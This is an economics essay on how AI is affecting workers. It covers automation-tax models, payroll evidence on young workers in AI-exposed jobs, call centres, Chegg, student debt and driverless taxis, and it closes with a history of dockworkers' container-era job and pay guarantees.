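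The size of the problem depends mostly on how much income displaced workers recover. The long-serving Pennsylvania workers who stayed in work after a mass layoff recovered about 75 per cent of their old pay. If workers recover 75 per cent of their income rather than 30 per cent, the ten firms in the model automate about 20 per cent too many jobs rather than 90 per cent. Workers recover less when layoffs come faster than new jobs, so a fast transition makes the problem worse. If displaced workers end up with better jobs than before, firms automate too little.

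Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model probably overstates the loss. In its basic version, firms make as many goods after the layoffs as before and sell them for less, so part of what owners lose goes to customers as lower prices. This version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that if owners do spend some, the loss shrinks but usually remains. They argue that a model with many industries would show a bigger problem, because laid-off workers cut back everywhere. But the money firms save goes to owners and AI companies, who also spend and invest in other industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas noted in March 2026 that displacement on the scale the model requires had not yet appeared.

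### Taxing automation or delaying it

One objection to all these arguments is that delay gives up real gains. Lehr and Restrepo (2024) partly accept this in *Optimal Gradualism*, where they favour a temporary tax on automation but find no benefit from slowing the technology itself.

Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year. A machine that does the job for $48,000 saves the economy only $2,000. A 10 per cent tax raises the machine's price to $52,800, so the worker keeps the job and society gives up only that small saving. Another machine does the same job for $20,000. With the tax it costs $22,000, so the firm buys it anyway, and the government collects $2,000 that it can pass on to workers. A ban or a moratorium would give up the $30,000 a year that the second machine saves. The tax also supports the pay of people who still compete with the machine, because its price limits what firms will pay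 them.

Lehr and Restrepo applied their model to American routine jobs from 1985. They estimate that only 2.7 per cent of workers a year left these jobs for unaffected ones, so it would take about 26 years for half of them to leave. Their incomes were 12 per cent down by 2000 and took until 2025 to recover. In the model, the best policy is a tax on automation of 7.5 to 10 per cent during the first decade, followed by a gradual reduction, and this removes the affected workers' losses entirely.

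The tax does much less for people whose losses are severe. American workers who competed with Chinese imports lost the equivalent of 9.5 to 12 per cent of their welfare, and the best temporary tariff only reduces the loss to below 9 per cent.

Colombia cut its effective tariffs by 37.5 per cent in two years from 1990. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that this pace was justified only if workers could leave the exposed industries at 20 per cent a year. The actual rate was about 3 per cent, and the best policy would have kept a quarter of the original tariffs in place ten years later. The case for going slowly is strong when workers are stuck, but it weakens quickly if they can move, borrow or get direct help. Lehr and Restrepo say that help aimed at the affected workers would be better than a tax, but that governments often can't tell whether someone lost a job to technology or for ordinary reasons.

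The case for a slower transition also depends on how much better the machine is than the worker. According to the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), the effective tax rate in the United States is 25.5 per cent on labour and 5 per cent on software and equipment. Firms may therefore automate jobs that machines do hardly any better than people. Slowing this kind of automation costs society almost nothing, and evening out the tax rates would be a natural first step.

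Most of the taxes that Americans proposed in 2026 would raise money without slowing automation much. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists several, including a 3 per cent levy on AI companies' revenue from using their models, suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a 10 per cent surcharge on AI usage fees, reserved for displaced workers. If AI does a $60,000 job for $18,000, the surcharge adds $1,800 to the cost and the levy about $540, which is too little to make a firm keep the employee. The usage fees also cover AI that helps people do their jobs, and none of the models above gives a reason to tax that.

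Taxes on AI could still pay for help. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that replacing an employee with AI cuts the payroll taxes that fund pensions and health care, and that a tax on AI usage could make up some of the difference. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes a bill that would tax tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure usage. If AI caused mass unemployment, the money would pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

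Spending the tax revenue on helping displaced workers back into work might do more than the tax itself. In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling the number of people who can return to work each year lowers the productivity gain needed to justify fast adoption from 7.2 to 3.4 per cent, without slowing adoption. This only works if the extra retraining places lead to jobs, and retraining programmes have a mixed record.

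## What AI has cost workers, firms and licence holders so far

By mid-2026, AI had not caused layoffs on the scale that models of a fast transition assume. The clearest change is that some American employers are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. Many of the larger losses in the news are forecasts, and a high AI exposure score doesn't mean anybody has lost a job.

### What American payrolls show

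The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used the records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that ADP served from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, measured mainly as the estimated share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could help a person do in about half the time.

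Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations. This growth is not typical, because firms that stay in business for five years tend to grow faster than others, but there is no sign of widespread job loss.

Workers aged 22 to 25 have done much worse. Their employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 per cent over the same period, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The same calculation gave 15 per cent in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

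Employers shrank these jobs mainly by hiring less. After 2022, young workers left or lost their jobs at a lower rate than before, and the rate fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in others. Base pay hardly varied with exposure, although the records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the better-paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to study how people use AI in each occupation. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher for handing tasks over. Where people mostly use Claude for help with tasks they do themselves, employment was flat or rising, especially among workers over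 40.

When telephone exchanges switched to dial, experienced operators lost the most. AI has affected workers differently, partly because each exchange switched over all at once, while AI takes over an occupation's tasks a few at a time. An employer can respond to that gradual change by not replacing the next person who resigns.

The other likely reason is that language models have learned from the same textbooks as new graduates. A new accounting graduate mostly knows what those textbooks teach, while an accountant with 20 years' experience also knows which of a client's figures to doubt. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal, written-down knowledge, but this pattern was no longer statistically clear once they accounted for the share of each occupation's workers who have degrees.

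### Whether AI is the cause

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. A study by Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for jobs exposed to AI were already falling that year. Brookings cites the study in a review that calls the evidence on AI and jobs inconclusive. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also found that the decline began before the chatbot's release.

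Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and several other explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group. If a rival explanation were responsible, the gap should shrink after the researchers account for it.

| What the researchers accounted for | Remaining gap for ages 22–25 |
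|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| How sensitive each occupation is to interest rates | 18 points |
| How much remote work each occupation offers | 15 points |
| The share of workers with a degree | 9 points |

Excluding computer occupations leaves the gap almost unchanged, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller, so over-hiring by technology firms during the pandemic doesn't explain the gap either.

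Accounting for education halves the gap. In a second sample of firms, it cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 points could be due to chance. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller gap is AI's share. Or AI may be replacing the knowledge that a degree provides, in which case accounting for education hides some of AI's effect. The payroll records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

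The pandemic complicates the timing. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed, because office work continued while shops and restaurants closed. It has since fallen about 30 points. The fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and relative employment is now about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level. A return to pre-pandemic patterns would have ended in 2022, and interest rates have since come down, but the gap has kept growing.

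A more serious weakness is that the gap is much smaller in national data. In the Census Bureau's yearly survey, the most exposed young workers fell behind by about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP records. Both sources show similar gaps of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Part of the difference may come from changes to the survey's population estimates. The 19 per cent figure therefore seems a fair description of young people in white-collar firms, but not of young Americans in general.

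Other measures show little or no effect on employment. Brookings cites an analysis by Eckhardt and Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less for workers in occupations more exposed to AI. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, reports that Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and American employment in June 2026. Company announcements are a poor guide because, as Brookings points out, it is more flattering for a chief executive to blame layoffs on AI than to admit to having hired too many people.

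AI is probably responsible for some of the shortfall among young workers. Interest rates and remote work are unlikely to explain why the young were hit hardest in just those occupations where people hand their tasks to a chatbot. The decline was also sharpest in the states that use Claude most. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI has caused, and how much of the shortfall is due to AI is still unknown.

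### What happened in Danish firms that adopted chatbots

If chatbots replace young workers, firms that adopt them should hire fewer young people. American payroll records don't show which firms use AI, but a Danish survey does. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and customer support staff. They linked the answers to government records of each worker's monthly pay and hours.

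Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare people who used chatbots at work with people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. The effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out an average change larger than 2 per cent in either direction. On a $60,000 salary, that is at most $1,200 a year, while a worker whose pay drops by a quarter after a mass layoff loses $15,000. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), ruled out average changes larger than 1 per cent and estimated that chatbots saved users an average of 3 per cent of their work time, or about an hour a week.

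In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and provided tools and training, 93 per cent of workers had used a chatbot and 28 per cent did so daily. About 17 per cent of users in workplaces with such initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. Users were also somewhat more likely to change occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' did. There were too few of them to affect average earnings. Ambitious people may be quicker both to try a chatbot and to change jobs, which could explain part of the link.

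Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but it fell no faster in firms that had adopted chatbots than in firms that hadn't. This is the best evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms buy chatbots and stop hiring graduates.

The Danish comparison between firms is weaker evidence that AI has had no effect at all. A firm with no chatbot may still hire fewer juniors because its managers expect AI to do the work soon, or because it buys services from a supplier that uses AI. The comparison would miss both effects. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since then. Data from 2025 and 2026 would be far more informative, as AI systems can now carry out much longer tasks without help.

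### What a missing first job costs

Counts of displaced workers include only people who lost a job, so they exclude anyone who never got a first job in the occupation.

Suppose a graduate cannot get into an exposed occupation and takes a job that pays $5,000 a year less. After five years the gap widens to $15,000 a year, because experienced people in the occupation earn a premium. If the graduate never gets in, the present value of the loss over a 40-year career is about $252,000 at a 4 per cent discount rate, of which only $22,000 comes from the first five years. If employers start hiring again and the graduate enters as a beginner five years late, the loss is about $59,000. The loss therefore depends mainly on whether the graduate ever gets in.

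*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites two studies in which people who graduated during a recession went on earning less for years. It also cites a study of young American men who had lost jobs, whose earnings were 18.3 per cent lower at first and still 9.1 per cent lower after five years. Today's graduates are in a somewhat different position, because employers go back to hiring the same kinds of people after a recession but may not do so after AI has taken over beginners' tasks.

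Many of these graduates have already invested in their training. The teenagers who reached working age after a city switched to dial telephones had not paid to train as operators, but a 23-year-old programmer may have spent four years on a degree chosen before ChatGPT existed. That graduate has paid for the skills that colleges teach but lacks those learned only on the job.

The harm could spread from entrants to incumbents, for example as the entrants get older. Someone who was 25 in late 2022 is now 28 or 29, and a smaller gap has begun to appear among workers aged 26 to 30. In one of the ADP samples, their employment growth was about 7 points lower in the most exposed occupations. In the other it was 5 points lower, which could be chance.

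Layoffs could also follow once AI takes over work faster than people leave. If 4 per cent of staff leave each year, an employer that hires nobody for four years still has 85 per cent of its workforce. It has to lay people off if AI takes over more than 15 per cent of the work in that time and demand doesn't grow. AI may also learn more of what experienced workers know.

The trend may instead correct itself. Firms that stop hiring beginners will eventually run short of experienced staff, which would raise the pay of those who remain and give firms a reason to train people again. But firms have usually trained beginners in exchange for simple work at low wages, and if AI does that work for less, trainees have little left to offer. Punongbayan argues for paid apprenticeships for this reason, though firms that offer them still risk losing the people they train.

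### Call centres

Call-centre work is the current job most like that of a telephone operator. Agents answer a stream of short requests, many of which chatbots can handle. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) puts yearly turnover in American call centres at 30 to 45 per cent, close to the rate at the telephone exchanges.

The available counts of call-centre jobs point in different directions.

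| Who is counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre workers worldwide (Revelio Labs) | December 2023 to autumn 2026 | −5.3% |
| Customer service representatives in the United States (official figures, cited by Contact Center Pipeline) | 2023 to early 2026 | −3.7% |
| Contact-centre and business-process workers in the Philippines (industry association, cited by The Straits Times) | 2025 | +3.7% |

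*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs in October 2026, found that worldwide call-centre employment had been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, after no such fall since 2009. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs, but after ChatGPT's release they stalled or shrank while other office jobs kept growing. That makes a general slump an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't rule out causes other than AI that affect only call centres.

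The Philippine industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employs 1.68 million. This is consistent with Revelio's figures, since companies may be moving calls from expensive countries to cheap ones while needing fewer agents overall. Punongbayan notes that the industry might have grown faster without AI, and that total employment can grow even as AI removes some jobs. In one study he cites, AI assistance helped support staff resolve 15 per cent more issues an hour. At that rate, a centre needs 13 per cent fewer agents for the same work, so its workload must grow by 15 per cent to keep everybody employed.

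The industry has also cut its target of employing 2.5 million people in all its business services by 2028, and now expects 2.14 million at best. Punongbayan thinks the original target was too ambitious because it required growth of about 9.6 per cent a year. American proposals to discourage companies from sending calls abroad may also be holding back expansion.

Revelio also traced where people in middle-income countries went after leaving a call centre. Half of those who moved on took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 per cent reached technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher than before. The figures show that the better office jobs are growing without taking in many former agents. They include people who left by choice, so they don't measure losses caused by AI.

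Few agents have much occupation-specific skill that could be stranded, because training is short and most people soon leave. The larger loss may be a route into formal office work. Revelio cites International Labour Organization research which found that the jobs most exposed to automation in poorer countries are often the ones through which women and young people enter such work.

High turnover should make the decline less painful than the operators' was. A call centre that loses 30 per cent of its agents a year and replaces none of them shrinks to about half its size in two years without layoffs. But some of those who leave are moving to another call centre, which they can't do if every centre has stopped hiring. A company may also close a whole site at once.

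The research firm Forrester expects that half of call-centre staff could lose their jobs to AI by 2030, according to *Половине сотрудников кол-центров предрекли потерю работы из-за ИИ* (2026), Lenta.ru's summary of a Bloomberg article. That would mean cutting the workforce by about 16 per cent a year for four years, several times faster than any decline in the table. The measured loss so far is about a tenth of the predicted one, but the declines are getting steeper, so Forrester may turn out to be right.

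### Who would find it hardest to recover

Manning and Aguirre estimate how well American workers would cope if AI did cost them their jobs. They gave each of 356 occupations, covering 95.9 per cent of the workforce, a score for adaptive capacity made up of four parts:

- **Savings:** the typical worker's wealth, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses and subtracting unsecured debts such as credit cards.
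- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are large or growing.
- **Location:** how densely packed with jobs the places are where its workers live.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

For each part, they calculated how many standard deviations each occupation was above or below the national average, so that dollars and ages could be added together. They averaged the four results with equal weight and ranked the occupations. A score of 14 means the average worker in the occupation is better placed than 14 per cent of American workers.

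| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

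Exposed workers are on average better placed to adapt than others, because many of them are well-paid professionals with savings. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million people, or 4.2 per cent of all workers, are in occupations in both the most exposed and the least adaptable quarters. About 5 million of them are secretaries, office clerks and medical secretaries. They are most common in university towns and state capitals, where large institutions employ many clerks, and rarer in technology centres such as San Jose.

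These 6.1 million people have not lost their jobs, and Manning and Aguirre do not predict that they will. Translators have the highest exposure in the table, at 82 per cent, but that figure estimates what AI could do, not how much work they have lost.

The score may also be too reassuring about some groups. It rates an occupation as adaptable if its skills resemble those of many other jobs, even if AI is taking over those jobs. A secretary's skills transfer most easily to other clerical work, which is just as exposed. The score also treats youth as an advantage, although young people have so far borne most of the measurable harm. It estimates how easily workers could recover, not how much they would lose. A financial analyst with large savings can afford a long search for work, but has a much bigger wage premium to lose than an office clerk. Manning and Aguirre cite one study in which workers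 with bachelor's degrees lost 20 per cent of their pay after displacement, while high-school dropouts lost 3 per cent, and another from Sweden in which better-educated workers lost less.

### Companies whose product AI replaced

Chegg sells online homework help, and a chatbot can now answer many of the same questions. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $51.85 million, 50.7 per cent less than a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026). Revenue fell to $46.5 million in the third quarter, and the company expected $38 million to $40 million in the fourth, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). If that forecast is right, quarterly revenue will have fallen by over 60 per cent since the second quarter of 2025. In July the New York Stock Exchange warned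 Chegg that its shares had spent 30 trading days below the $1 minimum, as Bennett (2026) reported in *Chegg gets NYSE notice after 30 days below $1.00*.

Chegg's decline is one of the clearest cases of a company losing its business to AI, though some of the decline probably has other causes, including the return to classrooms after the pandemic. Unlike workers with stranded skills, Chegg's shareholders could have sold early or also held shares in the firms that make the chatbots.

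AI could raise or lower call-centre companies' profits, but agents would lose work either way. TP, one of the largest companies, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the chief executive of its competitor TaskUs has said that AI could reduce the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent. For example, a company might charge $100 million for a service that costs it $90 million to provide. If AI cuts that cost to $54 million and the company can keep its price, its profit rises from $10 million to $46 million. If competition forces the price down to the same markup over costs, the price falls to $60 million and the profit to $6 million. Clients might also run the AI themselves and pay the company nothing.

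### Study debt

For most workers, the closest equivalent to a mortgaged taxi medallion is a student loan, a fixed debt repaid from income that may not arrive. Suppose a graduate borrows $60,000 at 6 per cent over ten years for a degree expected to raise pay by $15,000 a year. The payments are about $8,000 a year, which leaves $7,000. If AI cuts the pay increase to $5,000, the graduate is $3,000 a year worse off in the short run than without the degree.

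When income falls, a student loan is harder to escape than a medallion loan. Hundreds of medallion owners handed over their medallions and filed for bankruptcy, but a graduate can't hand over a degree, and American law makes student loans much harder to clear through bankruptcy than most other debts. However, a student loan has no balloon payment after three years, and federal borrowers can choose a plan that ties repayments to their income. Most degrees are also useful in more than one occupation, while a medallion can only be used to run a cab.

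Damage to graduates' finances is still mostly an inference. The payroll data show fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI but no fall in pay for those who get one. In occupations where more than 70 per cent of workers have degrees, young people's employment has declined whether AI exposure is high or low, so AI may not be the main reason that a particular graduate can't repay a student loan. The risk is greatest for students who borrow now for narrow professional training, because their repayments will run well beyond the period for which anyone can predict what AI will do.

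### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, and a New York taxi medallion could lose value well before they take its customers. The October 2026 price of about $100,000 is consistent with a rent of $18,000 a year, an 8 per cent discount rate and a 10 per cent chance each year that the rent ends. If buyers raised their estimate of that chance to 20 per cent, the medallion would be worth about $64,000 (18,000 / 0.28), even if the cab still earned as much.

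Driverless cars would leave drivers worse off than they were when Uber arrived. A cab driver in 2014 could switch to driving for an app, but driverless cars compete with both cabs and apps, so New York's 87,000 app drivers and 13,000 yellow cab drivers would be looking for other work at the same time. Driving skill earns only a small premium because so many people can drive, so most of their loss would come from time without work and lower pay afterwards. App drivers would also lose the small scarcity value of their vehicle licences.

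Medallion owners might gain if the city required every driverless cab to have a medallion. They could keep part of what they saved on drivers, and the price of a medallion could rise while the drivers lost their jobs. If the city let driverless cars pick up street passengers without a medallion, owners would lose the extra income they earn because medallions are limited.

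## How dockworkers traded work rules for guaranteed jobs and pay

Dockworkers had far more say over containers than taxi drivers have over whether a city admits driverless cabs, because a ship earns nothing while it waits to unload. During the 1960s and 1970s, dockworkers' unions in the United States and Britain used that power to win money, guaranteed pay or guaranteed jobs as the machines arrived, while telephone operators got nothing comparable.

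### What the container did to dock work

Before containers, gangs of dockers handled cargo piece by piece. Men in the ship's hold built sacks and crates into loads, a winch lifted each load in a sling, and more men on the dock took it away and stacked it. A container cuts out nearly all of this work. Workers fill it at a factory or warehouse, and a crane lifts the whole box on or off the ship.

Container ships first called at British ports in 1966, and within ten years containers carried 80 per cent of the British trade that could go in them (El-Sahli and Upward 2017, *Off the Waterfront*). On the US West Coast, dockworkers moved about 0.84 tons an hour in 1960 and 4.7 tons in 1977 (Keesling 1979, *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*). The cargo they handled nearly tripled over those years, but their total hours fell by half.

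In the mid-1960s, the average British docker earned about 30 per cent more than the average man. Little of this premium can have been a return on training, since the census classed most dockers as unskilled. Part of it compensated for dangerous work. The rest was probably a scarcity rent, which the unions protected by controlling who could work on the docks and how.

On the West Coast, the union and the employers jointly registered dockers and supervised the halls that sent them to ships. The union had also built up work rules. Many kinds of load could not weigh more than 2,100 pounds. Each hatch had eight men in the hold, four working while four rested. When goods arrived on a pallet, dockers had to set them down on the dock and move them to another pallet before loading them onto the ship.

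These rules spread the work among more men at the shippers' expense, much as New York's cap on cabs raised owners' incomes at the passengers' expense. They also wasted labour, so employers and dockworkers could both gain from a deal to scrap them. Suppose a rule keeps four unneeded men on a ship at $25 a day each, and each could earn $15 a day elsewhere. Scrapping the rule saves the employer $100 a day and costs the men $40 a day in total. Any daily payment to the men between $40 and $100 leaves both sides better off.

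The rules were also losing value. Keesling writes that leaders of the West Coast union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), saw trucks and railways taking coastal cargo from ships, and that they feared the government might impose worse terms. In 1957 they informally decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that dockers held in their work rules.

### The bargain of 1960

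In 1959 employers agreed to make a first payment of $1.5 million into a fund for dockers in return for permission to bring in labour-saving machines. They also promised to keep the registered workforce at its 1958 level, apart from attrition. Nobody had yet settled how to share out the money or what employers would get for further payments.

The full deal followed on 18 October 1960 in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization*, which the employers' association signed with the ILWU. Employers could now use any machine and no longer had to hire "unnecessary men". The minimum crew in the hold fell from eight to four, but rose to six for unloading by hand and eight for loading by hand. Dockers stopped moving goods between pallets. The old weight limit still applied only where men built and moved loads as they had when the union first negotiated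 it.

In return, employers agreed to add $5 million a year to the fund for five and a half years, which brought it to $29 million. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966), a history of pay bargaining on the coast, the money would top up weekly pay when machines cut a man's hours, finance early retirement, provide lump sums at normal retirement, and add to death and disability benefits. Employers also promised not to lay off any fully registered man because of automation.

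The $29 million fund works out to about $1,800 for each of the 16,428 dockers, clerks and foremen the ILWU had on the coast in 1958, or roughly 16 weeks' basic pay at the 1960 rate of $2.82 an hour. The promise of no layoffs was probably worth more than the fund.

The pay guarantee also had limits. It covered hours lost to the new methods but not hours lost to a fall in trade, although the two were hard to tell apart. If the fund ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion. Employers could also withhold up to $13,650, about one day's share of their yearly contribution, for each day that dockworkers stopped work in breach of the deal.

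Dockers probably had little need of the guarantee in these years. Trade grew so fast that, after a small dip, the hours worked on the coast rose from 23.8 million in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966. When the parties renewed the deal in 1966, they dropped the pay guarantee. They put $34.5 million into the fund over five years, mainly to persuade older men to leave.

A docker aged 62 or over with 25 years' service could now collect $13,000 on retirement, nearly two years of basic full-time pay. To stop men waiting for a better offer, the contract took $83.33 off this sum for each month a man worked after qualifying, up to $3,000. The fund could have given the full amount to about 2,650 men if it had paid for nothing else.

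### Whether the union sold too cheaply

Keesling estimates that higher productivity saved West Coast employers nearly $4.1 billion in labour costs between 1960 and 1977. Keesling calculates how many hours each year's cargo would have taken at the 1960 pace, subtracts the hours dockers actually worked, and multiplies the difference by that year's hourly labour cost.

This method, applied to Keesling's yearly figures, gives savings of about $96 million from 1961 to 1965, when employers were paying into the $29 million fund. It gives savings of about $625 million from 1966 to 1970, when the fund was $34.5 million. On these figures, dockers received about 30 cents through the fund for each dollar saved in the first period and less than 6 cents in the second.

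The comparison makes the deal look worse for dockers than it was. The 1966 contract also raised wages by 90 cents an hour, which was probably worth more to them than the fund. The savings figure excludes what employers spent on cranes, terminals and ships. It also counts savings on all the cargo, but at the old productivity labour would have cost about $18.50 a ton in 1977 instead of $3.31, and much of the cargo would not have been shipped or would have gone by another route.

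Even so, the union agreed to a price in 1960 and renewed the deal in 1966, before anyone knew how much money containers would save. Employers calculated their contributions by tonnage, but the total was fixed. A payment linked to the savings would have given dockers a share of the later gains.

### B men, casual workers and the 1971 strike

Only "fully registered" men, whom dockers called A men, could claim the 1960 benefits. B men were on probation and could work only when there were not enough A men for the jobs. According to the entry *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960* on Kris Yotam's wiki, B men still received the ordinary welfare and holiday benefits in the union's contract, but nothing from the fund. Casual workers, who had no registration, also got nothing from the fund.

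When work was short, B men and casuals lost hours first, so the employers' promise to the A men cost less to keep. The deal also excluded anyone who joined the docks later, because the memorandum covered "present" fully registered men, minus attrition.

Some dockers thought that even the A men had lost by the deal. *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, on the San Francisco history site FoundSF, says the union submitted to a speed-up of work and new tiers in the workforce. The memorandum did forbid heavier workloads for individual men. But a docker who thought a load was too heavy generally had to move it first and complain afterwards, unless there was a genuine danger to health or safety. The critics have a point, because the old rules had let men refuse.

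By the end of the 1960s, containers were eliminating dock work faster than trade could replace it. Hours worked on the Pacific coast fell by 19 per cent in 1970. On 1 July 1971, about 15,000 dockers began the first coastwide strike in 23 years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975*, the strike closed the ports for 134 days in all, interrupted when President Nixon obtained a court order sending the men back to work.

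The dockers wanted a full week's work or pay, and they wanted to fill and empty containers themselves. Members of another union, the Teamsters, were doing much of that work in warehouses that handled less-than-full loads. The settlement of February 1972 guaranteed A men 36 hours' pay a week and finally gave B men a guarantee too, but only of 18 hours. To help finance the guarantee, employers would pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that outsiders had filled or emptied within 50 miles of a port.

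The same year, a federal pay board cut this settlement's first-year raise from 72 cents an hour to 42 cents, and in May a judge ruled the container tax illegal. The pay guarantee remained, but the employers had capped it at $5.2 million a year.

The cap on employers' contributions limited the protection when many men were idle at once. From 1973 employers put in $6 million a year, or about $115,000 a week, and if claims exceeded that, the weekly payments shrank. At a basic rate of about $5 an hour, a man with no work was due $180 a week, so the money covered about 640 such men out of 13,000. If a tenth of the workforce had no work, each idle man would get about half of the guaranteed sum. Any money left at the end of a quarter went towards making up earlier shortfalls.

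The guarantee has nonetheless lasted. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Annual Report 2020* (2020) still lists a Pay Guarantee Plan, almost half a century after the strike. In a letter to the port about a terminal in Los Angeles, the association (2019) also wrote that more recent contracts allow automation.

### Guaranteed income on the East Coast

East Coast dockers belonged to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), and bargained for a yearly income. They first won a charge on containers. In November 1960 arbitrators ordered New York employers to pay between 35 cents and $1 a ton into a fund for dockers, depending on how much of the ship's space was fitted out for containers.

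Charging employers by the ton also solved a problem with funding pensions and health care. Employers had paid for these by the hour worked, so each hour of work that containers saved reduced contributions to the pension fund while the number of pensioners stayed the same.

The longest fight was over the size of work gangs. New York employers used gangs of 20 men for general cargo, and in 1962 they asked to use as few as eight. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *North Atlantic Longshoremen, 1934-71* (1972) describes a strike that totaled 39 days and ended in January 1963 with an agreement to study the question. In the 1964 negotiations, the union indicated it might accept smaller gangs in exchange for a guaranteed yearly wage. Three neutral advisers recommended that exchange, along with limits on new workers entering the docks.

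The contract took two strikes to settle. About 60,000 men walked out on 1 October 1964 and went back under a court order. Their leaders reached a deal in December, but the members voted it down in January 1965 and struck again. New York dockworkers accepted the contract on 28 January. Gangs would shrink to 18 men in 1966 and 17 in 1967, 15 per cent below the old size, and eligible workers would get at least 1,600 hours of work or pay a year.

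After another strike, New York raised the guarantee to 2,080 hours a year from April 1969, or 40 hours a week. A docker who found 1,200 hours of work would get pay for the other 880. Employers deducted 8 hours for every day he refused work or failed to turn up, so ten such days would cut his payment to 800 hours. They also deducted holiday pay and unemployment benefit.

Other ports promised less. From late 1969 the guarantee was 1,800 hours in Baltimore and 1,600 in Hampton Roads, Virginia, and a man there had to have worked 700 hours in an earlier qualifying year. During the talks, employers outside New York had said they could not afford 2,080 hours. Boston adopted that figure but excluded anyone who joined the industry after 1 October 1968. A port that was losing traffic had to pay for more idle hours with charges on fewer tons of cargo.

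Older West Coast dockworkers had an incentive to leave, because those who stayed on after qualifying for the 1966 payment lost part of it. In New York, older dockworkers with a guaranteed full year's pay had good reason to stay even when there was no work. The New York guarantee gave each man more security, but it probably slowed the departures that would have reduced its cost.

### The contract of 2025

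East Coast dockworkers still bargain over machines. In October 2024 they struck for three days, and in February 2025 nearly 99 per cent of those voting approved a six-year contract. *U.S. dockworkers approve a 6-year contract that will avoid a strike* (Wiseman, 2025) reports that the deal raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63. The contract bans full automation but gives ports more freedom to bring in other new technology, as long as they hire new workers when they do.

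The 1960 deal let the workforce shrink and compensated the men already employed. The 2025 contract requires employers to add workers along with machines, which protects new workers as well as current ones. The amount of protection depends on how many workers a port must hire for each machine. If a semi-automated crane replaces two workers and the port has to hire one, jobs still disappear, but more slowly.

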